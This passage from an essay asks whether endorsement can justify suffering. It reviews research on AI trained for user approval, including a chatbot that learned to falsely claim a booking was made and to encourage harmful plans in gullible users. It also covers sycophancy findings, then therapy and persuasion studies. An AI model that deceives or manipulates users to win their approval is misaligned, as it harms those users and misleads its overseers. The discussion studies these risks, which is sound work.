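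The origin of the animal's wish troubles many readers. Parents evolved a readiness to suffer for their children, but nobody gave it to them in order to exploit them. The breeder wanted beef without a bad conscience, and presumably kept breeding until he had an animal that would say yes. It would have said yes however bad the force-feeding was, so the diners can infer from its answer only that the breeder succeeded.

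A farmer who must obey a rule against unnecessary suffering could treat his cattle better or breed cattle that approve of how he treats them. Under the endorsement criterion, both would fully satisfy the rule, and breeding may be cheaper. English law on breeding avoids this by comparing an animal with others of its species not bred that way. If a farmer bred a cow to welcome force-feeding, the test would still be how force-feeding affects its health and welfare. Neither the cow's enthusiasm nor a higher price would excuse him.

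None of this settles what Arthur should do once the cow exists. The cow has no earlier self whose wishes anyone overrode, and it may be bitterly disappointed if he orders the salad. Its wish to be eaten is a reason for outsiders to hesitate before forcing a long life on it, and perhaps even a reason for Arthur to order the steak. But the breeder can't defend himself by citing that wish, because he gave it to the cow in order to have a defence.

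## AI systems trained to win users' approval

Breeding a cow that wants to be eaten would take many generations. An AI system could get people to approve of their own suffering much faster, because it can talk to them every day and change what they think.

An AI system could learn to persuade people to endorse their suffering without anyone intending it. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which scores a system's responses and gradually makes it more likely to give the kinds that score well. Suppose a company gives warehouse workers an AI assistant and scores it by the endorsement criterion, so that it loses a point for every hour of suffering a worker doesn't endorse. If one worker's job is ruining his back, the assistant can stop losing points by helping him get a lifting aid or find other work, or by convincing him that a sore back is what a man puts up with to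 feed his family. The score is the same either way, and persuasion may be easier because it doesn't need his employer's help.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was chosen to measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. When nobody gains from a runner's approval of her race, her approval is decent evidence that the race was worth it. If an AI system is trained to win her approval, the training will favour anything that raises it, including things unrelated to how well her life is going. The assistant might not need to change the warehouse worker's mind to get his approval, since it could ask him about his job on payday.

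### How persuasion pays off

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mathematical model of this problem. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a system's actions change the world and a fixed reward function scores each step. In the paper's model, the actions can change the person too. The person's "cognitive state" covers his preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. He can therefore give the same action a very low score before it has changed him and a very high one afterwards.

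In their example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The same numbers fit the warehouse worker. Each week the assistant either leaves him alone, which scores 0, or pushes him to accept his job. He hates the first push and rates it −100, but it persuades him, and he rates every later push +100. If the pushes stop, he goes back to his old view.

The table gives the total score for pushing him over one, two and three weeks, depending on whose ratings count.

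| Weeks of pushing | His rating at the time | His first self's rating | His last self's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | −300 | +300 |

If his rating at the time counts, pushing him produces a net loss over one week, breaks even over two and produces a net gain over three. The total after *n* weeks is 100 × (*n* − 2), which keeps growing because he objects only once and approves every week after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the change than they could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change them.

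The last column is the closest to asking someone afterwards whether their suffering was worth it. A single push is rewarded immediately, because the man judges it after it has persuaded him. Carroll and colleagues think chatbots are usually trained in a similar way, since people rate a response after it has had a chance to persuade them.

Letting his first self judge is safe only because he started out opposed, so pushing him always loses. Suppose his foreman had convinced him, before the assistant arrived, that complaining is for weaklings. His first self would then rate every push at +100, and the assistant would keep pushing. If a physiotherapist later made him doubt the foreman, those doubts would not count in the assistant's score, and it would have a reason to talk him out of them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him again every few months may not free him, because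 he may only repeat what the assistant has kept him believing.

An assistant that served only a user's earlier self could also commit him to misery. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike the life once he had it. Such an assistant would get Derek to become a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he was. The retired judge who asked in advance for dialysis created a similar problem for her doctors.

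### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose ratings count. Applied to the worker, they have the following problems.

| Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| His own, week by week | Persuading him pays from the third week |
| His last self's | Persuading him pays immediately |
| His first self's | The assistant holds him to his first opinion, or makes his later self miserable |
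| Those of the man he would have become without the assistant | The assistant can't help him develop better preferences than those, and may still influence him badly |
| His own, week by week, but the assistant must not alter how his views develop | Often the assistant can do nothing |
| His own, week by week, but the assistant never plans ahead | The assistant is less useful, and can still use tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
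| Those of one version of him that somebody has picked as the right one | Somebody has to pick, and serving that version may turn him into a different one |
| Those of every version he could become, all of which must find the result at least as good as having no assistant | Any version can object, so often the assistant can do nothing |

All eight rules either allow influence that people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be much use. Carroll and colleagues proposed the last one themselves, and in their conspiracy example the only way to satisfy it is to do nothing. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change.

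The examples are small and use invented numbers, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. The student whose tutor refused to solve her probability problem might have rated the refusal −100 that evening, and later refusals +100 once she saw how they helped her. A score based only on ratings therefore can't distinguish the tutor from the warehouse assistant.

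A defender of the criterion could say that it requires reflective endorsement, which the persuaded worker's ratings don't measure. He might rate each push at +100 and still object, if he thought about it, to how he came to feel that way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a preference about being influenced. But a system scored on reflective endorsement needs some way to recognise it, such as a questionnaire about whether the worker knows the injury rates and has considered other jobs. Training would then favour whatever helped him pass, and coaching him on the answers might be easier than giving him real choices.

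### A chatbot that learned whom to exploit

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training for approval does to a chatbot. The researchers retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In some conversations, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking software failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that it had booked the ticket. In others, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it good ratings for encouraging them, so it learned to do that.

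Most real people presumably wouldn't reward a therapist for that, so the researchers reran the therapy conversations with a mix of users, only some of whom were easy to sway. Even when just 2% were, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else normal advice. The backgrounds hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers got the same result without giving it this information. If an assistant like this served a million workers, its average ratings could be excellent while it exploited 20,000 of them.

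Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to stop the harmful advice in therapy conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, but it did improve the chatbot's results on safety tests. Second, they used another language model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and began to talk users out of travelling, which the filtering model was worse at detecting.

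Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem and showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted 2% of users. When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Asking such a system whether it is acting in a worker's interests would therefore be of little use.

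All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows what training can do if a few users respond this way, but not how many real users would. Larger Google models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, though these are still small by current standards. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make the manipulation more effective.

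### What real users rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic or had close ties to it. They used automated classifiers to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a man's suspicion that his colleagues were spying on him, or write every message he sent to a woman he was dating. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

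The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of it got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Ratings differed more when the distortion seemed to have actually happened. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then told Claude things like "it wasn't me". Ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Most of these users kept their beliefs, although some had ended relationships or lost money because of them.

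The people who regretted their messages could see that something had gone wrong, because the other person might have blocked them and they still had their own idea of how they wanted to treat people. Someone who believes in a plot against him judges Claude by the belief that Claude confirmed, so he is grateful to it for seeing the truth. Approval can reveal a harm only if the person keeps the beliefs and values needed to recognise it. A worker who hurts his back by following the assistant's lifting advice will complain, but he may thank the assistant if it convinces him that every job ruins people's backs.

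The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks, because the researchers often identified distorted actions by the user's regret, and people who say they regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. Others may have acted against their values without noticing, and been satisfied. This way of identifying distorted actions doesn't explain the high ratings from users with false beliefs. But ratings were optional, the classifiers sometimes made mistakes, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The ratings were also immediate reactions, which are much less than reflective endorsement.

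On the stricter reading of the criterion, a false belief would disqualify the user's endorsement, as it did the gymnasts' endorsement of their weigh-ins. But the user can't apply that condition himself, because he doesn't know his belief is false.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which responses people will prefer and can be used to score responses in training. They had Claude write many responses to 360 invented prompts and picked those that the preference model scored highest. This didn't make responses that took over the user's judgment much more common, which is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't make them much less common either.

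### Flattery in training and in use

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users who tried it had liked it.

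Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that flattery is a predictable result of judging a chatbot by what users approve of at the end of each turn. They cite research in which people readily took personal advice from AI systems but were no better off, and other research in which flattering systems made people more dependent. They also accept that some pain, such as that of labour or hard exercise, can belong to a good life. This is another reason they think that how someone feels during a conversation is a poor guide to whether it helped.

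Flattery doesn't always win people's approval. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the chatbot should have corrected or questioned the user. They examined three datasets in which people judged which of several responses was better. In one, the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

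The preference for agreeable responses also depended on whom the researchers asked and how. When a user had made a mistaken claim about morality or a relationship, visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable response by 23 percentage points. Paid annotators from five countries, working on a project about differing values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company might therefore get a more honest opinion of its warehouse assistant from a varied group of outsiders than from users who happen to click a rating button.

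Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect when a chatbot had a profile of the user. Across 14 models, putting the profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A system that had to track what each worker endorses would need a similar profile.

### Anthropic's rule on reliance

A rule similar to the endorsement criterion is already in use. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, accepts reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can just provide it. If they have said that they want to become a better programmer, giving them finished code may not be in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support,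 Claude can give it while showing that it cares about them having other support too.

The rule comes from the 21 January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic expects to keep revising. At the end of November 2026, the constitution's web page still opened with the same account of the document's purpose. According to the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, though Claude may not always live up to it.

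The rule is narrower than the endorsement criterion because it concerns reliance, not when suffering is necessary. It also depends on what a person *would* endorse, so a thumbs-up can't satisfy it. Askell and colleagues add other requirements, including honesty, attention to the person's long-term wellbeing and avoiding flattery. Those requirements would rule out reliance that a user welcomed only because Claude had flattered her.

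The endorsement criterion still leaves open which version of the person does the reflecting. A woman who has talked to Claude every evening since her divorce might sincerely endorse her reliance on it, though the idea might have appalled her before the divorce. She may have learned that it helps, or a year of such evenings may have left her with few friends to compare it with. Claude would have to find out which, and it can't do that just by asking whether she approves.

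A rule like this can also go wrong in training if another AI system judges whether responses follow it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised attractive values such as supportiveness and empathy, and another with a judge instructed to play those values down. The first model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised this rate and sometimes lowered it. Even so, a developer who asks an AI judge what users would endorse on reflection should check that the judge isn't just rewarding responses that sound kind.

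### Endorsement as one constraint among five

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose making a person's later endorsement one of several conditions a system must meet. They start from Carroll and colleagues' model but think the most cautious of its eight rules achieves too little, since doing nothing always satisfies it. In their view, AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so the aim should be to govern that influence.

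Their condition on endorsement is *D*(*τ*; *θ*) < *ε*. Here *τ* is everything that happened, *θ* is the person's preferences at the end, *D* is how dissatisfied he is with *τ* when he judges it by those preferences, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction the designers will allow. Taken alone, this condition has the same weakness as the last column of the worker's table, because a system can meet it by changing *θ*. The other four conditions are meant to prevent that:

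- The system mustn't shift a person's preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
- It mustn't make the factual beliefs behind his preferences less accurate.
- It mustn't set his immediate wants and his deeper values against each other for long.
- When it is unsure what he wants, it should keep his options open.

These conditions would rule out much of what the warehouse assistant might do. If it told the worker that every job ruins people's backs, it would fail the second condition. If he turned down a better job because of what it said, it might fail the fourth. But an assistant that told him only true and encouraging things about his job, a little at a time, might meet all five conditions and still leave him lifting boxes with an injured back.

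The limit on influence can also be too strict. The health programme in Andhra Pradesh greatly changed women's preferences by teaching them something true, and a tight limit might have stopped it halfway. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed anyway is a poor guide when their existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. They also leave open how to measure the change, where to set the limits and what to compare it with. Each of these choices takes some of the decision away from the person whose endorsement was supposed to decide the matter.

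### Asking first, asking later and asking someone else

A company could ask workers what they want before the assistant can influence them. One worker might say that he wants help putting up with night shifts until his daughter finishes school, but doesn't want anyone to talk him out of leaving after that. His answer is fairly good evidence of what he wants, because the assistant didn't influence it. To avoid locking him in, the company would have to let him change his answer, preferably after a few weeks without the assistant.

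The company could also give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its workers. If that half came to endorse their jobs more than the other half did, but had the same injuries, hours and pay, the assistant would probably have changed their attitudes rather than their working conditions. The difference between the two halves would show how much endorsement the assistant had produced, but not whether its influence was manipulative, since it might have helped some workers notice something good about their work.

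Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer an optional mode trained and judged by later outcomes, such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. Users could choose whether it should simply do what they ask, think with them or challenge them, and could always overrule it. Asking people after a month would identify many of those who regretted sending Claude's messages, but it would miss those whose false beliefs lasted and would give persuasion more time to work. Anderson and colleagues also note that later outcomes are hard to observe and hard to trace to a particular conversation, so developers tend to train on whatever they can measure immediately. And a system trained to reduce regret can do so by convincing people that everything was for the best.

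An outside reviewer could check facts that the worker may have wrong, such as how often people in his job injure their backs and whether a lifting aid exists. But in the booking experiment, where a reviewer's decisions fed into training, the chatbot learned behaviour that the reviewer didn't recognise as harmful. A reviewer would be harder to get around if the findings never reached training, though someone would then have to act on them in another way, such as by withdrawing the assistant.

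*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) would give reviewers a different standard. It argues that because people's preferences change and depend on the situation, a general assistant should follow the norms of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake in it should negotiate and agree on. People already expect a physiotherapist not to talk a patient into ignoring an injury, even if the patient would later be grateful. Such a norm would protect the worker well, but he would be relying on a standard that other people had helped to set, much as a young gymnast relies on the judgment of adults.

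### Keeping endorsement out of training

The most direct remedy is never to train a system on endorsement. The company would still ask workers whether they endorsed what they went through, but would use their answers only to check the assistant, as a school might use an exam that its teachers never see. The answers would then be better evidence, because the assistant would not have been trained to change them.

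Even if the company trained no version of the assistant to persuade, it could still select for persuasiveness when deciding what to release. If it built twenty versions and chose the one with the highest endorsement, it could be choosing the most persuasive. OpenAI's flattering update had this problem too, because users' approval affected the decision to release it as well as its training. The company could reduce the risk by using endorsement only to reject versions that workers disliked, not to rank the rest.

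The assistant would still need some other score. Suppose the company lowered the assistant's score for all suffering, endorsed or not, and forbade it to interfere with suffering that the person endorsed. The assistant would gain nothing by persuading the worker to accept his back pain, because the pain would still count. But if a worker who runs marathons asked about training, the assistant could improve its score by talking her out of running. As long as suffering counts in the score and endorsement decides what the assistant may do about it, the assistant can gain by changing what people endorse.

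It would be safer to score the assistant on narrower things that it can't improve by changing anyone's mind, such as whether it described the injury risks accurately and sent the request for a lifting aid to the right manager. Even these scores could become targets, and an assistant that did well on them might do less good than one with a broader goal. But the assistant would gain nothing if the worker accepted his pain. If he turned down the lifting aid, the assistant would have to respect his decision, and its score would be the same as if he had said yes.

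## Helping someone find meaning in suffering, or manipulating them

An assistant that gains nothing when a worker accepts his pain may still meet people who need help accepting theirs. Therapists, nurses and friends often give this help. A friend might tell a grieving man how much his wife relied on him in her last months, and he might find his grief easier to bear. The friend has changed what the man endorses, and few people would call that wrong. So the criterion can't exclude every endorsement that somebody else has influenced, and anyone who applies it has to distinguish help like this from manipulation.

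### Frankl on unavoidable suffering

Viktor Frankl, a Viennese psychiatrist, survived Auschwitz and lost his wife, parents and brother in the Holocaust. In *Man's Search for Meaning* (1946), he argued that people can find meaning by creating something, by loving or experiencing something, and by the attitude they take towards suffering they can't avoid. An elderly doctor came to him in despair over his wife's death two years earlier. Frankl asked what would have happened if the doctor had died first. The doctor said she would have suffered terribly. Frankl replied that he had spared her that suffering, and in exchange he had to survive and mourn her. The doctor shook his hand and left.

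Frankl had given the doctor a reason he could check, since he knew his wife and could judge how she would have coped alone. He presumably still wished she were alive, but he could now endorse his grief because she had been spared living without him.

Frankl thought people could find meaning in suffering, but he insisted that the suffering be unavoidable. He denied that people need to suffer to find meaning, and said that if they can remove the cause of their suffering, whether psychological, biological or political, the meaningful thing to do is to remove it. "To suffer unnecessarily is masochistic rather than heroic," he wrote. This is stricter than the endorsement criterion, which counts a runner's blisters as necessary if she endorses them, even if better socks would have prevented them. Frankl could perhaps accept her tired legs, because she can't run a marathon without tiring them, but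 he would want her to prevent the blisters.

The literary critic Lawrence Langer objected that Frankl's language of meaning makes the camps sound more bearable than they were, and that it fits few of the people who died there. A milder version of the problem can arise in a hospital, where a patient who believes that meaning is always available may feel she has failed if she finds none.

### Meaning-centred psychotherapy for cancer patients

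William Breitbart, a psychiatrist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and his colleagues turned Frankl's ideas into a treatment for people with advanced cancer. According to *PAM trial protocol*, they wanted to help patients who felt despair, had lost their sense of meaning or wished to die sooner. Breitbart (2016), in *Meaning-centered psychotherapy (mcp) for advanced cancer patients*, describes a group version with eight weekly sessions of an hour and a half and an individual version with seven one-hour sessions. The group sessions combine teaching, discussion and exercises:

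1. Patients learn about sources of meaning and describe moments when life felt especially meaningful.
2. They discuss who they were before cancer and who they are now.
3. They look at the legacy they were given, such as their family and upbringing.
4. They consider the legacy they are living now and hope to leave.
5. They talk about the limits life has set them, including death, and the attitude they can take towards them.
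6. They discuss creativity, work, courage and responsibility, including what they have left unfinished.
7. They turn to love, beauty and humour.
8. They look back over the sessions and talk about their hopes for the time ahead.

Only the fifth session is mainly about facing what can't be changed, and none involves asking a patient to approve of having cancer. She can think her illness is a pointless disaster and still find meaning in recording stories for her grandchildren.

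Breitbart and his colleagues have tested the therapy in four randomised trials.

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, group | 90 | Supportive group therapy | Greater improvement in spiritual well-being |
| 2012, individual | 120 | Massage | Better spiritual well-being and quality of life after treatment, but no significant advantage two months later |
| 2015, group | 253 | Supportive group therapy | Better quality of life, less depression and less hopelessness |
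| 2018, individual | 321 | Supportive therapy, or usual care with extra referrals | Small to medium advantages over usual care, and smaller ones over supportive therapy |

Meaning-centred therapy has real but modest benefits. *Individual meaning-centered psychotherapy for the treatment of psychological and existential distress* (2018) reports that the therapy beat usual care on five of seven outcomes, by 0.1 to 0.34 standard deviations. It beat supportive therapy only on quality of life and sense of meaning, by 0.19 standard deviations, so a typical patient in meaning-centred therapy would do better on these measures than about 58% of those in supportive therapy. The comparison with supportive therapy is more informative because those patients also had a sympathetic professional to talk to.

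Some results also depend on which patients are included in the analysis. The ASCO Post reports that in the 2015 trial the therapy also reduced distress from physical symptoms, but that analysis covered only people who had attended at least three sessions. When the researchers included everyone and made no statistical adjustments, only the three advantages in the table remained. The 2012 trial, reported in Breitbart, Poppito and colleagues' *Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial of Individual Meaning-Centered Psychotherapy*, lost about a third of its patients before the end of treatment, which is hard to avoid with people this ill.

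People who had finished cancer treatment seem to benefit for longer. In *Efficacy of meaning-centered group psychotherapy for cancer survivors* (2017), survivors who had the therapy were 0.6 standard deviations less distressed six months later than those who had usual care. They also reported more personal growth at three months (0.57) and felt more in control of their daily lives at six (0.66) than survivors who had supportive group therapy.

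In *Why is Meaning-Centered Group Psychotherapy (MCGP) effective?*, Rosenfeld, Cham and colleagues attribute the benefits to patients' stronger sense of meaning. This is plausible, though patients who have talked about meaning for eight weeks may also have learned to describe their lives as more meaningful. That would not as easily explain why they felt less depressed.

None of these trials tested whether patients came to endorse their suffering. A pilot trial of a version for people who look after cancer patients comes closer. *Meaning-Centered Psychotherapy for Cancer Caregivers* (Applebaum, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the therapy increased "benefit finding", which means seeing some good in a hard experience. Frankl's condition matters more for caregivers, because some of their suffering may be avoidable. A husband can't cure his wife's cancer, but a night nurse might relieve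 much of his exhaustion. A therapist should ask whether he could get a night nurse before helping him find meaning in sleeping three hours a night.

### Chatbots in the therapist's role

Many people now talk to chatbots about their distress. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built on generative AI, with 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used it for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list. On a 27-point depression scale, users' scores fell by 6.1 points after four weeks, compared with 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks the figures were 7.9 and 4.2. This is a large difference, but some of it may not be due to the chatbot, because people on a waiting list get no attention and know they are missing out. Researchers also monitored the conversations, while most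 people who confide in a chatbot have no one monitoring theirs.

A smaller trial that Spytska published the same year compared a chatbot with human therapists for women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Anxiety fell by roughly a third with the chatbot and by nearly half with the therapists.

Reappraisal means describing an upsetting situation in a way that makes it easier to bear. In 2024 Joanna Li, Alina Herderich and Amit Goldenberg asked people and GPT-4 to reappraise the same invented situations, and raters generally judged GPT-4's versions better. A good reappraisal of an invented situation may not give anyone lasting relief, though, and a reappraisal can be effective even if it isn't true.

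Symptom scores also can't show how a person came to feel better. A woman who leaves a cruel employer and one who learns to put up with him might both become less depressed. A therapist who knew them would see the difference, and so would the women, at least at first.

People in distress may be unusually easy to influence. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which acute distress made people more likely to accept new information as fact and act on it, particularly if it seemed to come from an authority. One chatbot user told other researchers, "it's pure science". Pendse and colleagues want chatbots to explain at the start what support they can give and to leave users to interpret their own experience, but they have not tested whether this protects anyone.

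### How far AI can change people's minds

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from politics and fundraising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems changed people's views on British policies by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for them and stood to win up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI increased the amount given per person by about 21 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, while talking to a professional canvasser increased it by about 7 pence. The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. When it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with coached debaters.

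Most of the effect faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Hidden persuasion in everyday chatbot use seems much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, it secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This changed their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation changed attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The lasting difference is probably smaller, since effects like this fade. But the experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change someone's politics by occasionally slipping in an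 argument.

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is weaker evidence about how people see their own pain. Economic policy may come up in a few conversations over two months, while someone who confides in a chatbot about his back may mention it every day. He has also heard people argue about taxes, but probably nobody argues with the chatbot about whether his back pain is good for him. He may want to believe that it is, because otherwise he is ruining his back for nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their persuaders were strangers, whereas a chatbot he has used for a year may feel like a friend.

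Other differences suggest that people would be harder to influence about pain. The worker's back hurts whatever the chatbot tells him. The chatbot also has fewer facts to use when the question is whether a loss was worth it, which may make it less persuasive if AI persuades mainly by supplying information. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that supplied facts without trying to persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, while one that had to argue without facts reduced it by 3.8. Nobody can tell from political experiments which of these differences matters most.

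In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with AI changed people's opinions even when researchers hadn't told the AI to persuade anyone. So a company can't show that its chatbot has no influence on users' views just by publishing the chatbot's instructions.

### What makes influence manipulative

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws the usual distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. Philosophers disagree about how to make this precise, and the same words can be manipulative under one account but not another.

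Suppose a chatbot tells two people, "This is making you stronger." One is a woman widowed in March. She chose the chatbot herself, and its makers trained it partly on users' approval. The other is the warehouse worker with the injured back. His employer supplies the chatbot and has told it to reduce resignations.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses to subvert their decisions. On this account, the employer manipulates the worker, because the worker doesn't know why the chatbot is encouraging him. The chatbot probably isn't manipulating the widow if its only aim is to comfort her and it is open about that.

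But influence can be manipulative even when it is open. The employer could announce that the chatbot's job is to keep people from leaving, and the chatbot could then make the worker feel guilty about letting his team down. He might see what it is doing and give in anyway. Influence can also bypass someone's reasoning with her full agreement. *PAM trial protocol* describes a study that adds very small doses of a psychedelic to meaning-centred therapy for cancer patients. If the drug makes ideas feel more profound than they are, it influences patients without giving them reasons, but they know they may be taking it and why.

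Robert Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. People should believe what the evidence supports, want what they have reason to want, and feel what suits their situation. A manipulator tries to move another person's lever away from the setting he thinks is right for that person. The employer does this if it knows that the job damages backs and wants the worker to worry less than he should. It would still be manipulating him if it announced its purpose, so Noggle's account handles the guilt-tripping chatbot better.

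On this account, whether someone is manipulating the widow depends on what the speaker believes. A sister who tells her that grief strengthens people, and sincerely thinks so, is mistaken at worst, but a psychologist who says it to cheer her up, knowing how weak the evidence for such growth is, is manipulating her. The test is hard to apply to a chatbot, because it isn't clear that a chatbot has a view about what she ought to believe. If Marušić is right that the reason for grief never goes away, anyone who comforts her might also seem to be manipulating her, by making her grieve less than she has reason to. Noggle could answer that a friend who helps her sleep isn't trying to make her feel less than the death deserves.

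Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless, choosing a way of influencing someone because it works and not because it shows the person good reasons. They don't need to hide anything or try to cause a mistake. This account fits chatbots well, because people can examine how a system came to produce a sentence without deciding whether it has beliefs. If training favoured "this is making you stronger" because users liked it, the sentence is manipulative even when said to the widow. The worker's case is clearer, since his employer would want him to hear it whether or not it was true.

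A developer could check for this kind of carelessness. Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, criticise chatbots that approve of users no matter how they behave, because approval that never varies teaches people nothing. They are writing about social skills, but the same idea applies here. The developer could describe a widow, a man with an injured back and a woman with an untreated tooth abscess to the chatbot, and see whether it says that each of them is growing stronger. If it does, it is saying so regardless of their situations.

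Klenk's account may count too many acts as manipulation. A nurse who holds a frightened patient's hand isn't showing him any reasons, and she does it because it works. Klenk could reply that she isn't trying to get him to believe or do anything in particular. If she held his hand to get him to sign a consent form, it would look much worse.

### Questions to ask about a particular case

Each account picks out something important, and none seems sufficient alone. Together with Frankl's condition, they suggest five questions about any attempt to change how someone sees their suffering:

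- Is the claim true?
- Could the speaker disclose the influence and its purpose?
- Can anyone still remove the cause?
- Who gains if the person accepts the suffering?
- May the person conclude that the suffering is pointless?

Speakers have to take responsibility for the truth of what they say, because listeners are bad at checking it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people's sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how much of what they heard was inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. "This is making you stronger" is plainly false of the worker's back, and nobody knows whether it is true of the widow.

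Claude can comfort someone without telling them something false. Askell and colleagues discuss someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that their grief reflects how much they cared. If the widow has kept her children fed and gone to work through the worst months of her life, Claude could tell her so.

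The constitution has a useful rule of thumb about disclosure. If Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable sharing, or that it expects would upset them if they found out, "this is a red flag for manipulation". The widow's chatbot could say, "You asked whether anything good could come of this, so I'm looking for something." The employer's chatbot would have to say, "The company wants fewer people to leave, so I'm encouraging you to stay." The constitution also bars businesses from turning Claude against their users' basic interests, for instance by having it exploit users' emotions.

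Disclosure can reduce a chatbot's influence if it covers the chatbot's purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling it as AI made no difference (13.1 points), because nearly everyone already knew. But when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. Some of the influence still seems to have survived scrutiny, and people may also get used to such notices and stop reading them.

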